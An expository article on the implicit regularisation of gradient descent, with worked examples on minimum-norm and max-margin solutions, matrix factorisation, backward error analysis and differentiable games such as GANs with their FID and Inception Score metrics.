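# Implicit regularisation of gradient descent in supervised learning and in games

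## Gradient descent on one loss and on several

In machine learning, implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to favour some solutions over others even though no term in the loss, the quantity being minimised, favours them. The procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A large neural network usually has an enormous number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly, and many of them would do badly on new data, but gradient descent tends to find ones that do well. Theorists have argued about the reason since the mid-2010s, mostly assuming a single loss. Their explanations do not automatically apply to systems in which two or more networks, each with its own loss, train against one another.

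### One loss

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. The model is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which for a neural network are its connection weights. The *training loss* $L(\theta)$ is the model's average error on the training examples. The goal is low error on new examples from the same source. Because the distribution of those examples is unknown, practitioners hold back some labelled examples and compute the *test loss* on them as an estimate. A model *generalises* if its performance on the training examples carries over to new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between its errors on new examples and on the training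 examples. A small gap alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that guesses at random also has one.

Gradient descent updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - h\,\nabla L(\theta_n),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss and the *learning rate* $h$ scales the step. (Most practical training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes it *stochastic* gradient descent.) As $h$ shrinks towards zero the steps merge into a continuous path, the *gradient flow*:

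$$\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

Along the gradient flow path, the loss changes at the rate $-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it falls until the gradient vanishes. Gradient descent takes discrete steps, which deviate from this path. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) calculate that the error after one step of size $h$ is of order $h^2$, and they explain implicit regularisation entirely by this error.

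The *Hessian* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. Its largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*, as in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). A flat minimum is one with low sharpness. For example, Barrett and Dherin use a toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that predicts $abx$ from an input $x$. If the only data point is $x = 1$, $y = 1$, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the curve $ab = 1$. The sharpness at a point on that curve is $a^2 + b^2$, so it is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and just over 16 at $(4, \tfrac14)$, though both settings fit the data perfectly.

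The gradient is zero at both points, so its length, the *gradient norm*, does not distinguish them. Some papers call a region flat when the gradient norm is small, which is a different property from low sharpness. Since $ab$ is the same at both points, the two settings make identical predictions on every input. Sharpness can therefore differ between parameter settings that make the same predictions, so connecting it to generalisation requires a further argument.

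*Explicit* regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. Weight decay, for example, replaces $L(\theta)$ with $L(\theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$, which favours small weights. *Implicit* regularisation has the effect of a penalty without one being added. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a penalty $R$ such that minimising $L + R$ gives the same result as running the training procedure on $L$ alone. They estimate $R$ from the mismatch between the loss gradient and the updates made during training. For gradient descent with early stopping, their method recovers the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts.

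The reason to study the training procedure comes from experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Standard image networks fitted their training data even after random labels had replaced the true ones, though their test error was no better than chance. The architecture therefore does not rule out solutions that generalise badly. Explicit penalties do not account for the good solutions either, because the same networks did only slightly worse on real labels without weight decay or the other usual regularisers.

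Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the claim that simple solutions, which gradient descent is said to pick, generalise. Classical learning theory proves a connection between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole *class* of models. The newer accounts appeal instead to a property of one model, such as small weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties such a property to generalisation. Evidence that gradient descent favours simple solutions is therefore not yet evidence that this bias explains generalisation.

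### Several losses

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, define a *differentiable game* as a set of players, each with its own block of parameters $w_i$ and its own twice-differentiable loss $L_i(w_1, \dots, w_n)$. Every loss may depend on everybody's parameters, but a player can change only its own block. Stacking up the gradient of each loss with respect to its owner's parameters gives the *simultaneous gradient*,

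$$\xi(w) = (\nabla_{w_1} L_1, \dots, \nabla_{w_n} L_n).$$

A *simultaneous gradient step* is $w \leftarrow w - h\,\xi(w)$, where each player computes its gradient using the others' parameters from before the step. Under *alternating updates*, the players take turns, so the second player's gradient uses the first player's updated parameters. With infinitely small steps, both schemes follow $\dot w = -\xi(w)$.

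Supervised learning is the one-player case. For two players, Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) single out two extremes in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*. In a *common-payoff* game, both players have the same loss, $L_1 = L_2 = E$. Training an ordinary network becomes such a game if one player controls the layers near the input and the other controls the rest. If the players update simultaneously with equal learning rates, the result is plain gradient descent on $E$. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's loss is the negative of the other's, $L_1 = -L_2$.

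With one loss, the goal is a local minimum. The usual counterpart in a game is a *local Nash equilibrium*, a point where no player can reduce its own loss by making a small change alone. Gradient descent need not converge to such a point, even from nearby. Letcher and colleagues give the example of two players who share the loss $xy$, where one controls $x$ and the other controls $y$. The origin is a local Nash equilibrium because $xy$ stays at zero if only one player moves. But the loss falls without limit if one variable increases while the other decreases, and gradient descent diverges in this way from almost any nearby point.

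To see where games depart from ordinary descent, Letcher and colleagues differentiate $\xi$ once more. The result is the *game Jacobian* $J$, which holds the derivative of every component of $\xi$ with respect to every parameter. For a single loss $J$ is just the Hessian, and it is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. In a game, the entry that links $x$ to $y$ comes from $L_1$ and the entry that links $y$ to $x$ comes from $L_2$, and nothing forces them to match. Any square matrix does, however, split in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

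$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J + J^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(J - J^\top).$$

Suppose the players' parameters are at a small displacement $u$ from a point where $\xi = 0$. Their velocity under the flow is roughly $-Ju$, so the squared distance $\|u\|^2$ changes at the rate $-2u^\top J u$. This equals $-2u^\top S u$, because $u^\top A u$ is zero for any antisymmetric matrix $A$. The symmetric part therefore moves the parameters toward the point or away from it, as the Hessian does for one loss. The antisymmetric part moves them at right angles to $u$, which makes them rotate about the point. This rotation can still affect where they end up, because it carries them into directions where $S$ acts differently.

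If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a *potential game*, and simultaneous descent is gradient descent on a single function. If $S$ is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call it a *Hamiltonian game*, after the equations of classical mechanics, and the flow conserves $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, which plays the role of energy. A zero-sum game can be a potential game, with no rotation. For example, if $L_1 = x^2 + y^2$ and $L_2 = -(x^2 + y^2)$, the simultaneous gradient $(2x, -2y)$ is the gradient of $x^2 - y^2$.

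Letcher and colleagues also use the split to define stability. They count a point with $\xi = 0$ as stable if $S$ has no negative eigenvalue there and $J$ is invertible. A stable point need not be a local Nash equilibrium. For example, the origin is stable when $L_1 = x^3 + xy$ and $L_2 = -xy$, although the first player could lower its loss by making $x$ slightly negative. A local Nash equilibrium also need not be stable, as the origin shows when both players have the loss $xy$.

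The decomposition splits the Jacobian at each point but does not split the game itself. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) and *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) both state that $\xi$ cannot in general be written as the simultaneous gradient of a potential game plus that of a Hamiltonian game. The second paper adds that the Jacobian depends on the choice of coordinates. Neither objection matters much for describing what happens near a given point in a given parametrisation, which is how most of the work on training uses the decomposition.

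### The game f(x, y) = xy

The function $xy$ behaves quite differently if $x$ minimises it and $y$ maximises it. The losses are now $L_1 = xy$ and $L_2 = -xy$, and the continuous flow is

$$\dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = x.$$

The Jacobian has 1 and $-1$ off the diagonal and zeros on it, so $S = 0$ and only the rotation is left. Along the flow, $x^2 + y^2$ changes at the rate $2x\dot x + 2y\dot y = -2xy + 2xy = 0$, so the players circle the origin, which is the game's equilibrium, and get no closer to it. Starting from $(1, 0)$, they are at $(\cos t, \sin t)$ after time $t$, and the value of the game is $\tfrac12 \sin 2t$, which rises and falls twice on each lap. Each player always moves in the direction that improves its own loss (or stands still, where its gradient is zero), but over a lap the other player's movement cancels the gain.

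The players are not jointly descending any other function of $x$ and $y$ either. Gradient flow on a single loss strictly lowers that loss until it comes to rest, so it can't return to a point it has left, whereas the players circle for ever. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, used the same game to warn that gradient descent may orbit an equilibrium instead of reaching it. Strictly, only the continuous flow orbits in this game; simultaneous steps of finite size spiral outwards.

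Most games mix the two behaviours. *Differentiable Games* (Grosse, 2022) gives the example $f = \tfrac12x^2 + 10xy - \tfrac12y^2$, again with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. Here $S$ is the identity matrix and the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are $\pm 10$. The players' distance to the origin shrinks like $e^{-t}$ while they rotate around it at ten radians per unit of time, so they make about 1.6 turns each time the distance falls by a factor of $e$. The players converge, but the flow is not gradient descent on any function, because its Jacobian is not symmetric.

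### GANs and the scores for their images

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the best-known differentiable game, the *generative adversarial network* or GAN. One network, the generator $G$, turns random noise $z$ into an image. The other, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and outputs a probability that it came from the real data. Training adjusts $D$ to maximise, and $G$ to minimise,

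$$V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

If $D$ and $G$ could be any functions, the only solution would be for the generator to reproduce the data distribution exactly and the discriminator to output ½ for every image. With neural networks, $V$ is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives as the reason the classical convergence results do not hold. Early in training, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ gives the generator hardly any gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested having $G$ maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. That version became the usual one, and Grosse points out that typical GANs are therefore not zero-sum. The original algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues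 also alternates, taking $k$ discriminator steps for each generator step ($k = 1$ in their experiments).

Neither player's loss is a useful guide to the quality of the images, as Letcher and colleagues remark, since each measures success against an opponent that keeps changing. GAN researchers grade the images separately. Salimans and colleagues proposed the *Inception Score*, which uses a ready-made image classifier called Inception. Write $p(y|x)$ for the classifier's label probabilities on a generated image $x$ and $p(y)$ for their average over all generated images. The score is

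$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. Salimans and colleagues advise computing it on a large sample, such as 50,000 images.

The Inception Score involves no real images from the data that the generator is supposed to imitate. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, repaired this with the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. They run real and generated images through Inception, record the activations of a late layer, and summarise each set by its mean $m$ and covariance $C$. With the subscript $r$ for the real images,

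$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_r - 2(C C_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues distorted photographs of faces with noise, blur, swirls and black rectangles, FID rose steadily with the amount of distortion, while the Inception Score fluctuated or stayed flat.

FID is still the most popular score, but it is not very reliable. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that it underrates faces made by diffusion models, a rival kind of image generator, compared with human judges. The experiments in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) deliberately improved Inception-based scores without making the pictures look better, and according to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), the match with human judgement depends heavily on which network extracts the features.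 Heusel and colleagues also took their real images from the training set, so a generator that had memorised that set would score almost perfectly, and a low FID therefore does not indicate generalisation as a low test loss does.

### What the bias could mean in a game

A flat or simple minimum is a property of a single loss, and the $xy$ game shows that the idea carries over poorly to two. With $y$ fixed, the first player's loss is linear in $x$, so its second derivative is zero, and the same holds for the other player. Every point in the plane is therefore perfectly flat by each player's own sharpness, yet the players still move in circles. The length of the simultaneous gradient doesn't help either, because it is constant along each circle. GANs can nevertheless be trained with gradient steps of finite size, and some runs produce much better images than others. If finite steps still favour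 some outcomes over others when there are several losses, it is unclear which outcomes they favour and whether those outcomes are desirable.

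## How the path of gradient descent favours simple solutions

When minimising a single loss, gradient descent favours some solutions over others even if its steps are infinitely small. The bias then comes from the path the parameters take, which depends on where they start, how the model turns parameters into predictions, and the update rule. Theorists can often work out where the path ends for linear models and products of matrices, but they mostly can't for deep networks, where the evidence for an implicit bias comes from experiments.

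### Networks that could have memorised their data

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing size on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Classical theory predicts that test error falls at first, then rises once the network has more capacity than it needs. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as the network grew further. The same happened when they randomised 5% of the labels to provoke overfitting. They suggested that the optimiser favoured solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with a small norm, and that extra units made still simpler solutions available.

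*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* describes an experiment in which networks were trained with the same settings on true and random labels. On CIFAR-10, a small Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted all 50,000 training images with both sets of labels. Without any explicit regulariser, it scored 85.75% on test images after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels; random guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

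Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same network and optimiser and reached the same training accuracy, so none of these can explain by itself why only one run generalised. An implicit bias can help explain this only in combination with the data. If gradient descent finds roughly the simplest function that fits the labels, true labels may allow a simple function where random labels do not. This idea is hard to test without a definition of "simple", which theorists can supply for linear models.

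### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a model has two parameters and its data amount to the single equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$. The loss $\tfrac12(x_1 + 2x_2 - 5)^2$ is zero along a whole line, which includes $(5, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2.5)$. Its gradient is

$$(x_1 + 2x_2 - 5)\,(1, 2),$$

which is always a multiple of $(1, 2)$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, gradient descent can therefore only visit points of the form $(s, 2s)$, and the only one of those on the line is $(1, 2)$. Its length is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, the smallest of any solution; $(5, 0)$ has length 5.

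Gradient descent converges to $(1, 2)$ here for any positive step size $h$ below 0.4. With $h = 0.1$ each step halves the remaining error, and with $h = 0.2$ a single step is enough. Sharpness doesn't affect which solution it reaches either, because the Hessian is the same everywhere, with a largest eigenvalue of 5.

The argument works for any number of examples. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the inputs, so that the loss is $\tfrac12\|Xw - y\|^2$ and its gradient is $X^\top(Xw - y)$, a weighted sum of the inputs. From a start at zero, $w$ stays in the span of the inputs. Every other solution has the form $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, which makes $v$ perpendicular to all the inputs and hence to $w$. Then

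$$\|w + v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2,$$

so the solution that gradient descent reaches is the shortest one. Stochastic gradient descent has the same property, since the gradient for one example is a multiple of that example's input. A start away from zero has a component perpendicular to the inputs that training never changes, and the parameters end at the solution nearest to the start. In the example, a start at $(3, 0)$ leads to $(3.4, 0.8)$.

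The norm of a solution is, on its own, a poor predictor of how well it generalises. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* also reports minimum-norm fits to MNIST with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a very large set of derived features. The fit to raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets cut the error to 0.6% but raised the norm to 390. Because the preprocessing changed the features, these results don't show that a solution with a larger norm would have done as well on either set of features.

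The meaning of "short" also depends on how the model uses its parameters. Suppose the same equation has $x_1 = u_1^2$ and $x_2 = u_2^2$, and gradient flow acts on $u_1$ and $u_2$. With $r = x_1 + 2x_2 - 5$, the chain rule gives

$$\dot x_1 = -4r\,x_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -8r\,x_2.$$

Each unknown now grows in proportion to its own size, and $x_2$ grows at twice the relative rate of $x_1$. If both start at $\alpha$, then $x_2/\alpha = (x_1/\alpha)^2$ at all times. The end point is about $(1.35, 1.82)$ for $\alpha = 1$ and about $(0.16, 2.42)$ for $\alpha = 0.01$, and it approaches $(0, 2.5)$ as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. That limit is the solution with the smallest $|x_1| + |x_2|$, known as the $\ell_1$ norm, and minimising this norm tends to set many parameters to zero. Squaring the parameters has changed which solution gradient descent reaches, although the loss and the data are the same as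 before. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that, with squared parameters, the end point of gradient flow approaches a solution of least $\ell_1$ norm as the starting values shrink to zero, provided that the limit exists and fits the data.

### Classification and the widest margin

In least squares, the weights converge. Classifiers usually use the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x})$ for an input $x$ with label $y = \pm1$, which never reaches zero. If some $w$ puts every training point on the correct side of the boundary, the data are *linearly separable*, and making that $w$ longer always lowers the loss. The weights then grow without limit, so there is no smallest-norm solution, but the classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of $w$.

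Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the *maximum-margin* separator, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training point is as large as possible. Engineers had long computed this boundary deliberately, with support vector machines. Gradient descent finds it because of the loss's exponential tail. Once all points are on the correct side and $w$ is long, each one contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-y\,w^\top x}$. Points far from the boundary soon count for almost nothing, and the updates become weighted sums of the nearest points only. A direction built from the nearest points alone, with non-negative weights, satisfies the optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem. Formally,

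$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. Neither the starting point nor the step size affects the limit, as long as the steps are small enough to converge, because the growing first term swamps whatever the start contributed.

The loss falls like $1/t$, but the direction converges extremely slowly. Its distance from the limit falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why continuing to train can help after the training error has reached zero. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its training error fell from 0.6% to zero between epochs 200 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and its validation error fell from 11.1% to 8.9%. Over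 the same period the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because the growing weights made the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. Their theorem covers linear classifiers, and deep networks only when a single layer is trained, so this run illustrates the theorem but does not test it.

Although this limit takes exponentially long to reach, *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that rough alignment comes much earlier. In simulations on two small datasets, the direction of the weights settled near the maximum-margin direction while their length was still growing slowly. The paper's theorem guarantees less than the simulations suggest. For data with margin $\gamma$, scaled so that no input is longer than 1, it typically guarantees fast alignment only up to a cosine of about $\sqrt\gamma$.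 With $\gamma = 0.04$, that is a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of 78 degrees.

For deep networks, *Position* (2026) cites a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to *homogeneous* networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. Lyu and Li also saw the margin keep growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted their training data. Such a result is hard to interpret because the margin is now relative to the norm of all the network's weights, and as Soudry and colleagues point out, it is generally unclear what a preference over weights implies about the function the network computes. Non-linear networks also have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so something else must determine which one training favours.

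### Filling in a matrix

In matrix completion, a learner sees some entries of a matrix and has to predict the rest. The visible entries are the training set and the hidden ones are the test set. The hidden entries can't be predicted unless the matrix has some structure. The usual assumption is low *rank*, which means that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. The *singular values* of a matrix measure the strengths of its patterns, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

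Gradient descent on the matrix's entries would never move the hidden ones from their starting values, since the loss doesn't depend on them. The learner can instead write the matrix as a product, $W = W_2W_1$, which is a two-layer linear network, and train the two factors. Gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero then tends to find low-rank solutions, even when the factors are large enough to produce any matrix.

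Gunasekar and colleagues used 50 × 50 matrices to study a related problem, in which the learner sees weighted sums of a matrix's entries. The solutions came close to having the smallest possible *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. They conjectured that gradient descent reaches this minimum exactly in the limit where the starting values and the step size shrink to zero. They proved this for weight matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The squared parameters of the previous example are the special case in which every matrix is diagonal.

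Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, looked at cases where the conjecture was easier to distinguish from its rivals. They had gradient descent complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With plenty of visible entries, the minimum-nuclear-norm matrix was the true matrix, and gradient descent found it too. With few, gradient descent accepted a higher nuclear norm in return for a lower *effective rank*, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter. Three factors produced a stronger effect than two. The reason is visible in how a singular value $\sigma_r$ changes under gradient flow with $N$ factors:

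$$\dot\sigma_r = -N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^\top\rangle.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss as a function of $W$, $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the singular vectors, and the inner product is the slope of the loss with respect to $\sigma_r$. The derivation assumes that neighbouring factors start out balanced, which is nearly true of small random starts. With $N = 1$, the multiplier in front of the slope is constant. With $N = 2$, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 under the same slope, and with $N = 3$ it moves about 464 times as fast. Large singular values therefore grow quickly while small ones stay close to zero.

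Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the result as a greedy search. Their simplest example has a fully visible symmetric target with eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and a start at $\alpha$ times the identity matrix. Each $\sigma_i$ then follows $\dot\sigma_i = 2\sigma_i(\mu_i - \sigma_i)$ and stays near zero until a sudden rise at about

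$$t_i = \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2\mu_i}.$$

For eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the rises come at times 1.7 and 6.9, and between them the model has almost exactly rank one. Li and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start behaves this way for two-factor problems in general: it fits the data as well as it can at rank one, and only then moves to a higher rank. They also construct a problem on which this procedure misses the minimum nuclear norm, so the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues is false in general.

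Perhaps some other norm would work? Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that none does, with a matrix that has a single hidden entry $w$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any norm stays near its minimum only if $w$ stays bounded, and the nuclear norm is smallest at $w = 0$. Every matrix that fits the three visible entries has determinant $-1$, but gradient flow on the factors cannot change the sign of the determinant, and a symmetric random start makes it positive half the time. From a positive start, the flow can approach a fit but never reach one. If the two off-diagonal entries are already 1 and the bottom-right entry is a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the determinant is $w\varepsilon - 1$, which is positive only if $w > 1/\varepsilon$. As the fit improves, $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so $w$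 and every norm of the matrix grow without limit. The matrix also gets closer to rank one, with singular values of about 100 and 0.01 at $w = 100$.

The effect does not require the visible entry to be exactly zero. If it is a small non-zero number, the norms can stay finite but still end up far above their minimum. Razin and Cohen conclude that a preference for low rank describes gradient descent better than a preference for small norms. Their experiments found a similar preference in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of non-linear network. The counterexample provides little evidence about generalisation, though, because the missing entry has no right answer. A preference for low rank improves predictions when the true matrix has low rank, and can make them worse otherwise.

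### How much the start and the optimiser matter

Changing the optimiser changes the preferred solution even for $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The gradient for $x_2$ is always twice the gradient for $x_1$, so the division cancels the difference and both parameters move by the same amount (ignoring a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero). Starting from zero, Adam can therefore only converge to $(\tfrac53, \tfrac53)$. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar change in classification, where Adam had not reached the maximum-margin separator after two million epochs on a small dataset. According to Bao's survey of later theorems, Adam and several other optimisers typically do maximise a margin, but one measured with a different norm.

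The influence of the starting point is clearest in the model from the previous section that predicts $abx$, with loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. Gradient flow gives $\dot a = (1-ab)\,b$ and $\dot b = (1-ab)\,a$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = 2(1-ab)(ab - ab) = 0.$$

The difference $D = a^2 - b^2$ never changes, and it determines where on the curve $ab = 1$ the parameters stop. The sharpness there is $a^2 + b^2 = \sqrt{D^2 + 4}$. Starting at $(0.1, 0.1)$ leads to $(1, 1)$, the flattest solution, while starting at $(4, 0)$ leads to a point close to the much sharper $(4, \tfrac14)$. In this example, a small initialisation produces a flat minimum even though no term or step penalises sharpness.

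The starting weights don't affect this model's final predictions, but in real networks they can affect them greatly. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 from random weights at 25 different scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap. Under the same conditions, the gap was 4.3 percentage points with Adam and about as small with two newer optimisers, AdamW and Muon.

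Plain stochastic gradient descent can also become less dependent on its starting weights. When Das and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.01 and added a strong weight penalty, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. With a standard, well-tuned recipe of momentum, weight decay, altered copies of the training images and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap vanished and test accuracy reached 94.2%, the best in the study. The networks used batch normalisation, which makes their output largely insensitive to the scale of most weights, so larger starting weights also act somewhat like a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. The experiments cover only one family of networks and one dataset.

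Even so, they fit poorly with explanations of generalisation that rely on gradient flow from a very small initialisation. The training closest to gradient flow was the most sensitive to its starting point, and the recipe that generalised best retained no measurable trace of it. Weight decay, an explicit penalty, erases some of the starting point's influence. Finite steps also erase some, since they conserve $a^2 - b^2$ only approximately, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate.

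## How a finite step size penalises large gradients

Gradient flow conserves $a^2 - b^2$ in the two-parameter model with loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, but a gradient step of size $h$ multiplies it by $1 - h^2(1-ab)^2$. For small $h$ this always brings $a^2$ and $b^2$ closer together, which favours the flattest solutions, where $a = b$. The error of a finite step therefore has a consistent direction. *Backward error analysis*, which numerical analysts developed to study step-by-step solvers of differential equations, finds that direction for any smooth loss. It constructs a slightly different flow that the steps follow more closely than they follow gradient flow.

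### From one step to a modified loss

Barrett and Dherin applied the technique to gradient descent. One step from $\theta$ leads to $\theta - h\nabla L$, with no higher powers of $h$. Now suppose that a flow starts from the same point and obeys

$$\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta) + h f_1(\theta),$$

where $f_1$ is an unknown correction. After time $h$ it has reached

$$\theta - h\nabla L + h^2\big(f_1 + \tfrac12 H\nabla L\big) + O(h^3),$$

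where $H$ is the Hessian. The term $\tfrac12 H\nabla L$ appears because the gradient changes as the flow moves, whereas a discrete step uses the gradient from its starting point throughout. The flow matches the step up to order $h^2$ if the bracket is zero, so $f_1 = -\tfrac12 H\nabla L$. Since $H\nabla L = \tfrac12\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, the correction is itself a gradient, and the new flow is

$$\dot\theta = -\nabla\Big(L + \frac h4\|\nabla L\|^2\Big).$$

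The function in brackets is the *modified loss*. Barrett and Dherin call the effect of its second term *implicit gradient regularisation*. One step of gradient descent deviates from the modified flow by order $h^3$ and from the original flow by order $h^2$. The derivation covers a single step, but *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) shows that the same flow can describe several steps in a row.

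For the loss $L = \tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ with $h\lambda = 0.2$, a gradient step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8, while the original flow multiplies it by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.819$ in the same time. The modified loss is $\tfrac12\lambda(1 + h\lambda/2)\theta^2$, so the modified flow multiplies $\theta$ by $e^{-0.22} \approx 0.803$, which reduces the error from 0.019 to 0.0025. Halving the step size divides the original flow's error by about four and the modified flow's by almost eight, consistent with errors of order $h^2$ and $h^3$. Because this loss has only one minimum, the penalty can change only how fast $\theta$ approaches it.

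The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. Rudoler and colleagues, who set out to recover the penalty's coefficient from observed updates, point out that a full-batch update equals $-h\nabla L$ exactly, so comparing it with $-h\nabla L$ would leave nothing to estimate. Many smaller gradient steps would be an imperfect substitute for the flow, because each step has a smaller version of the same error.

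The expansion also requires a small step. If $h\lambda$ is between 1 and 2 in the quadratic example, gradient descent still converges but jumps across the minimum at every step, which no one-dimensional flow can do. For general losses, Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that guarantees a good approximation below some learning rate, which depends on the size of the gradients near the starting point. They do not calculate this rate for real networks, but use experiments to argue that ordinary learning rates often fall below it.

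### The path changes but the minima stay

The gradient of the modified loss is $(I + \tfrac h2 H)\nabla L$, which is zero wherever $\nabla L$ is zero. Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of a non-negative loss is still a local minimum of the modified loss. The penalty therefore does not help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum. It also does not rank exact minima by sharpness, because it is zero at all of them. It can affect the final solution only by changing the path gradient descent takes.

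In the two-parameter model $\|\nabla L\|^2 = 2(a^2+b^2)L$, so the modified loss is

$$L\Big(1 + \frac h2(a^2+b^2)\Big).$$

On the curve of solutions, $a^2 + b^2$ is the sharpness. The modified flow drifts towards flatter solutions until the loss reaches zero. Barrett and Dherin ran the model with a target of 0.6 instead of 1, starting from $(2.8, 3.5)$. From there, gradient flow reaches a solution with sharpness 4.57, and gradient descent with their moderate learning rate of 0.025 reaches one with sharpness of about 4.18. The flattest solution has sharpness 1.2. More than half of the reduction in the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$ comes from the first step, when the error is largest. This fits Barrett and Dherin's view that the effect matters most early in training.

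They also added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly and minimised the sum with tiny steps. At the penalty strength corresponding to a learning rate of 1, the parameters reached the flattest part of the curve. Gradient descent with an actual learning rate of 1 diverges from the same starting point.

The penalty acts on the gradient norm rather than on sharpness, although Barrett and Dherin describe the regions it favours as flat. Near a solution with zero loss, $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is at most about $2L$ times the sharpness, and it comes close to this bound only if the remaining error lies in the sharpest direction. The toy model has one curved direction at each solution, so the gradient norm tracks sharpness unusually well there. In a large network, a small gradient along the training path is much weaker evidence about the sharpness at its end.

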